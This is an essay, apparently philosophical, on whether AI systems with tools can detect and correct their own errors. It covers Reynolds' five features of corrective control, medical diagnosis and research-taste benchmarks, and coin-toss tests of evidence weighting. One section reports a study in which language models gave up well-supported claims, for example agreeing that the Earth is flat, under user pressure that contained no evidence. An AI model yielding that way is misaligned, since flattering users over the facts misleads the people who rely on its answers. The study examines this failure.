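In 2022 Shanahan was cautious even about systems with cameras, since a model that says a picture shows a dog may be responding to the kennel. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, explains that he meant to say only when the word "belief" is appropriate, not what belief is. A person who wonders whether a pot is full of water can walk over, look inside and report back, and he regards such situations as the word's original setting. A simple chatbot can't do this, but he accepts that less caution is needed as engineers add images, web searches, the ability to run code and finally a robot's body. On this account, the difference between a person and the program is one of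 degree and lies in how each relates to the world.

### Inherited and live correction

Many current systems search the web and run code, so it matters which additions let a system correct itself. Reynolds grants that a language model's states may be about the world and asks what happens when one of them is wrong. Much of the text that models learn from reflects earlier correction by people, such as chemists who repeat measurements and editors who remove mistakes. A model can inherit the results, which Reynolds calls derivative answerability. This requires that the corrections were aimed at the facts. Propagandists also revise their texts, but usually to persuade, and a model trained on propaganda inherits those corrections.

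Live answerability requires that a new mismatch with the facts be able to change what the system produces now. A model's answer about Einstein's birthday can be sensitive to the facts through inherited correction alone. But if an election changes a country's government after training ends, a model without live sources will keep naming the old one.

Reynolds treats self-correction as a property of an arrangement, meaning the model together with any records, instruments, checking programs and human reviewers that can affect a particular answer. How long a correction lasts also depends on the arrangement. If a user points out an error in a chat, the model may revise its answer, but the revision disappears with the conversation unless the system stores it and reloads it later. Training on checkable answers has a similar limit, because the checker corrects the model only while the checker is running.

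### A lead measurement

An arrangement has corrective control if it can detect a new error and repair it. Reynolds lists five features that this requires, and each must be present to some degree along a single connected path. One of his examples is the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". Suppose the sample contains 5.1 mg, and a language model writes 3.2 because such figures are common in laboratory reports. An engineer then connects the model to an assay, an instrument that measures lead, and supplies a reference sample containing exactly 2 mg.

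| Feature | What it requires | Text alone | With the calibrated assay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target access | Changes in the fact reach the arrangement | The answer would be 3.2 whatever the sample contained | The reading depends on the sample |
| Detectability | The arrangement can register a mismatch | It has nothing to compare with 3.2 | It compares 3.2 with a reading of 5.1 |
| Independent checking | The check doesn't repeat the original error | A second answer from the model would probably follow the same patterns of text | The reading doesn't depend on what laboratory reports usually say |
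| Attribution | The mismatch indicates what needs to change | There is no mismatch to trace | The reference sample reads 2.0, so the fault lies in the draft and not the instrument |
| Uptake | The repair happens, and in time | Nothing prompts a repair | The model changes 3.2 to 5.1 before a doctor acts on the report |

The sentence means the same in both cases. If the sample had contained 3.2 mg, the model working from text alone would have been right by luck.

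Any of the five features can be missing while the others are present. Reynolds describes a thermometer with a separate monitor that correctly warns when the thermometer drifts. If everyone ignores the warnings, the first four features are present but there is no uptake. A search tool can fail at the first step by returning an outdated record, half a document, or a passage whose wording merely resembles the answer. The system then seems to consult a source, but the source has no useful effect on its output, and Reynolds calls such a tool decorative.

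Independence is the hardest feature to judge. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong, and a second model that also gets 100 wrong checks its answers. If they share 80 errors, the second model disagrees with only 20 of the first one's mistakes, and also with 20 of its right answers. If they share only 10, it disagrees with 90 mistakes and 90 right answers. Both checkers are equally accurate, but the one that shares fewer errors exposes more than four times as many mistakes. It also raises more false alarms, so the system needs a way to settle disagreements, such as another measurement. For this reason, Reynolds wants researchers to report both how often a checker repeats an error and how often it interferes with a correct answer.

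### What behaviour can't show

If Reynolds is right, each addition should help mainly with the tasks that need it. For example, a search tool should help mostly with medical questions that can be answered from published guidelines, and a measuring instrument mostly with questions that depend on a particular patient's blood. If search helped equally with both kinds of question, that would count against his distinction between routes. So far he has tested only the method of analysis, on simulated data.

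Even a clear result would not refute the view that only the amount of relevant information a system has matters, because guidelines and blood levels provide different information. A better comparison uses two systems that receive the same information. Both get the assay's reading of 5.1, but one revises its report and the other prints 3.2 anyway. An account that considers only the information each system receives wrongly predicts that they will do equally well.

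A defender of the view can save it by redefining information as whatever the whole arrangement uses to produce its answer. On that definition, the second system had less information after all. Reynolds points out that information in this sense can be made to fit any pattern of results, since anything that helps a system counts as more information. He concludes that behaviour alone can't identify the architecture that produced it, and that a cleverer behavioural experiment wouldn't change this. Researchers also have to trace the path from instrument to answer, and to define information before they see the results. Reliabilism's generality problem calls for the same discipline, because a reliabilist who chooses the relevant type of process afterwards can explain anything.

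A sufficiently flexible informational description will always fit a system's success. The success therefore can't show that the system does more than process information, and the description's fit is no evidence that processing information is all the system does.

The five features support one difference in kind. A model that learns only from text could improve for years and still have no route from this sample to its answer, so more training on text would not give it live correction. The difference lies mainly in the system's relation to the world, and partly in its inner process, since it must also use the signal. Both arrangements still process information. A thermostat has live access to the temperature but cannot check its own sensor. A second, independently calibrated sensor and a rule for resolving disagreements would give it some corrective control.

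This fits the continuity view, which now has a more exact account of a suitable connection. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar position, that a machine can produce justified outputs without understanding truth as long as it reliably tracks the truth. Davidson would object that replacing 3.2 with 5.1 is not the same as recognising that 3.2 was a mistake. The arrangement could record that its first figure was wrong and why, but he would still ask whether it had the concept of a mistake, and the five features don't show whether it did.

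### A place to test a claim

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that better connections to outside tools would not make a language model a knower. They describe its writing as a random walk through a network of words, in which each step depends on probabilities learned from text. They find "no internal symmetry break between truthful and false continuations" in this process, and so conclude that the model has no way to test a claim within it. They say human judgment is also biased and imperfect, but that people get corrective feedback from the world, other people and institutions. In their view, search tools, other software and external memory make a model's answers *look* more reliable without supplying what normally makes reliability possible.

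A model chooses its next word by the same rule whether the result is true or false, but the probes showed that the activations that produce the word probabilities often differ between true and false statements.

The claim is even less convincing for systems with tools. When a programming system writes a function, runs it and gets an error message, the message becomes part of the text that the model continues. What the model writes next then depends on what happened when the program ran. A proof checker that rejects a faulty step has the same effect. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could answer that the testing happens outside the language model, which works as it did before. But doctors also rely on outside tests, such as blood tests. If instruments and institutions count as part of what makes human judgment reliable, a fair comparison has to count the machine's instruments too. Their warning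 does apply when a tool only makes an answer look better supported than it is, for example by adding an irrelevant citation.

### Systems that look for evidence

Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO has to work out which tests are needed, which is harder than running tests that someone else has chosen. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Science*, the system works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests, weighing each test's expected value against its cost. Several simulated doctors propose, debate and check diagnoses before the system settles on one.

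Park (2026) reports on the Korean news site iNews24 that the system was right on 83 percent of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General physicians were right on 36 percent with textbooks and internet searches, and 22 percent without. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent. Microsoft also estimates that the system cut the cost of diagnosis to a half or a third of that of existing systems.

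The comparison somewhat favors the machine, because in a real hospital specialists or teams would handle cases this hard, as Park notes. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that a simulation can't establish what would happen to patients, and that Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital. The scores also count only correct final diagnoses, not how often the system began with a wrong idea and dropped it because of a test. The debate among simulated doctors is a real check only if they tend to make different mistakes. An experimenter could measure both by planting a misleading early symptom and seeing which later results changed the diagnosis.

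*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolates the choice of evidence more carefully. On eight open-ended problems in AI research, the model under test designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments. The study compared 20 models released between 2023 and 2026 with 24 human experts who had the same budgets. With a budget of 40 hours of computing time on a GPU, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, did better than the expert baseline. The study's measure of how efficiently models use computing power has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

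Choosing experiments well requires identifying what is still uncertain and what result would settle it. These scores are therefore good evidence that some systems can direct a search for evidence and use what they find, which a text-only model answering from memory never has to do. Jaffe and Sherburn caution that the tasks were easy to verify, that the models didn't choose the problems, and that the models' gains came from modest improvements instead of new ideas.

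Researchers also have to judge plans before anyone carries them out. Anthropic built a test of this skill, TASTE, in which a model must identify which proposal experienced researchers prefer in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the test's answers about 77 percent of the time. A high score would show that a model shares the researchers' preferences. That is weaker evidence of truth-tracking than a good result on *TasteVal*, where the score depends on experimental results.

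### Evidence and pressure

A system that revises its answers may do so for bad reasons. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether models keep well-supported claims when a user challenges them without evidence. They used eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. The claims were that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth isn't flat, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. A simulated conversation began with the opposite claim and continued through 20 kinds of pressure, including appeals to friendship and requests that the model admit it couldn't verify its sources.

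Every model gave in to the user at least once. Older models typically did so within three to eight turns, and one DeepSeek model agreed that the Earth is flat after the user asked it to be "vulnerable". Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, often resisted appeals to friendship but gave in to philosophical arguments. They first conceded that their confidence only reflected their training data, then applied the same reasoning to the shape of the Earth.

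The test is strict. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and recorded a failure at any turn where the model endorsed the falsehood, or merely suspended judgment, in at least one run. If a model had a 5 percent chance of giving way at a turn in each run, the chance of a recorded failure at that turn would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. If the turns were independent, the chance of at least one failure in the whole test would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99 percent. The results therefore show that these models could give way, but not how often they did. The researchers didn't test people on the same conversations, and they acknowledge that a model may sometimes just be going along with the user. All 16 models are several releases old.

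Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models treat even arithmetic as something to defend by argument, whereas a person would keep a core belief even when unable to answer the argument against it. But core beliefs in their sense don't have to be true, and people often protect them by rationalising. A committed flat-earther would pass this test, much as a stuck thermometer passes the test of adherence. The models were wrong to back down because nothing in the conversation had any bearing on the shape of the Earth. Reynolds describes this sort of flattery as accurate tracking of the wrong target, since the answer varies with what the user wants to hear.

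A system that tracks the truth should move by the right amount when it gets real evidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured this with coin tosses, for which the right amount has an exact value. If an observer starts with no opinion about a coin and sees k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

One head in 2 tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give an estimate of 0.5 for the chance of heads. After one more head, the first estimate should rise to 3/5, or 0.60, and the second only to 22/43, or about 0.51. The same answer can therefore rest on very different amounts of evidence, and one can't tell how much from a single question.

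The researchers gave nine models either a record of earlier tosses or a summary of the counts, usually followed by 16 new tosses. They then calculated how many new tosses the old evidence was worth to the model:

w = m × a / S

Here m is the number of new tosses, a is how strongly the final estimate depends on the share of heads in the old evidence, and S is how strongly it depends on the share in the new. With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, an ideal observer gives the old evidence four times the influence of the new, so w is 16 × 4 = 64.

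The models were often far from this. Sixty-four tosses counted as 20 to 53 tosses when the model was given a record of them, and as 9 to 151 when it was given the counts, although both contain the same evidence. The largest model, with 397 billion weights, was no closer to 64 than the smallest, with 8 billion. Li and colleagues also shifted some models' activations to produce the answer a long record would have produced. In two small models, 16 new tosses undid the change, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. Changing a model's activations can therefore change its answer without making the new answer as resistant to counterevidence as real evidence would have made it.

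Li and colleagues think that the models carry forward an answer without the evidence behind it, and have to reread the text to recover the evidence's weight. Goldman allowed that people can stay justified in a belief after forgetting their evidence, but someone who remembers only the conclusion can't tell how much a new observation should change it. When the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, they gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form. They also followed the written count when it was wrong, so a counting error carried into the answer unless another part of the arrangement checked it.
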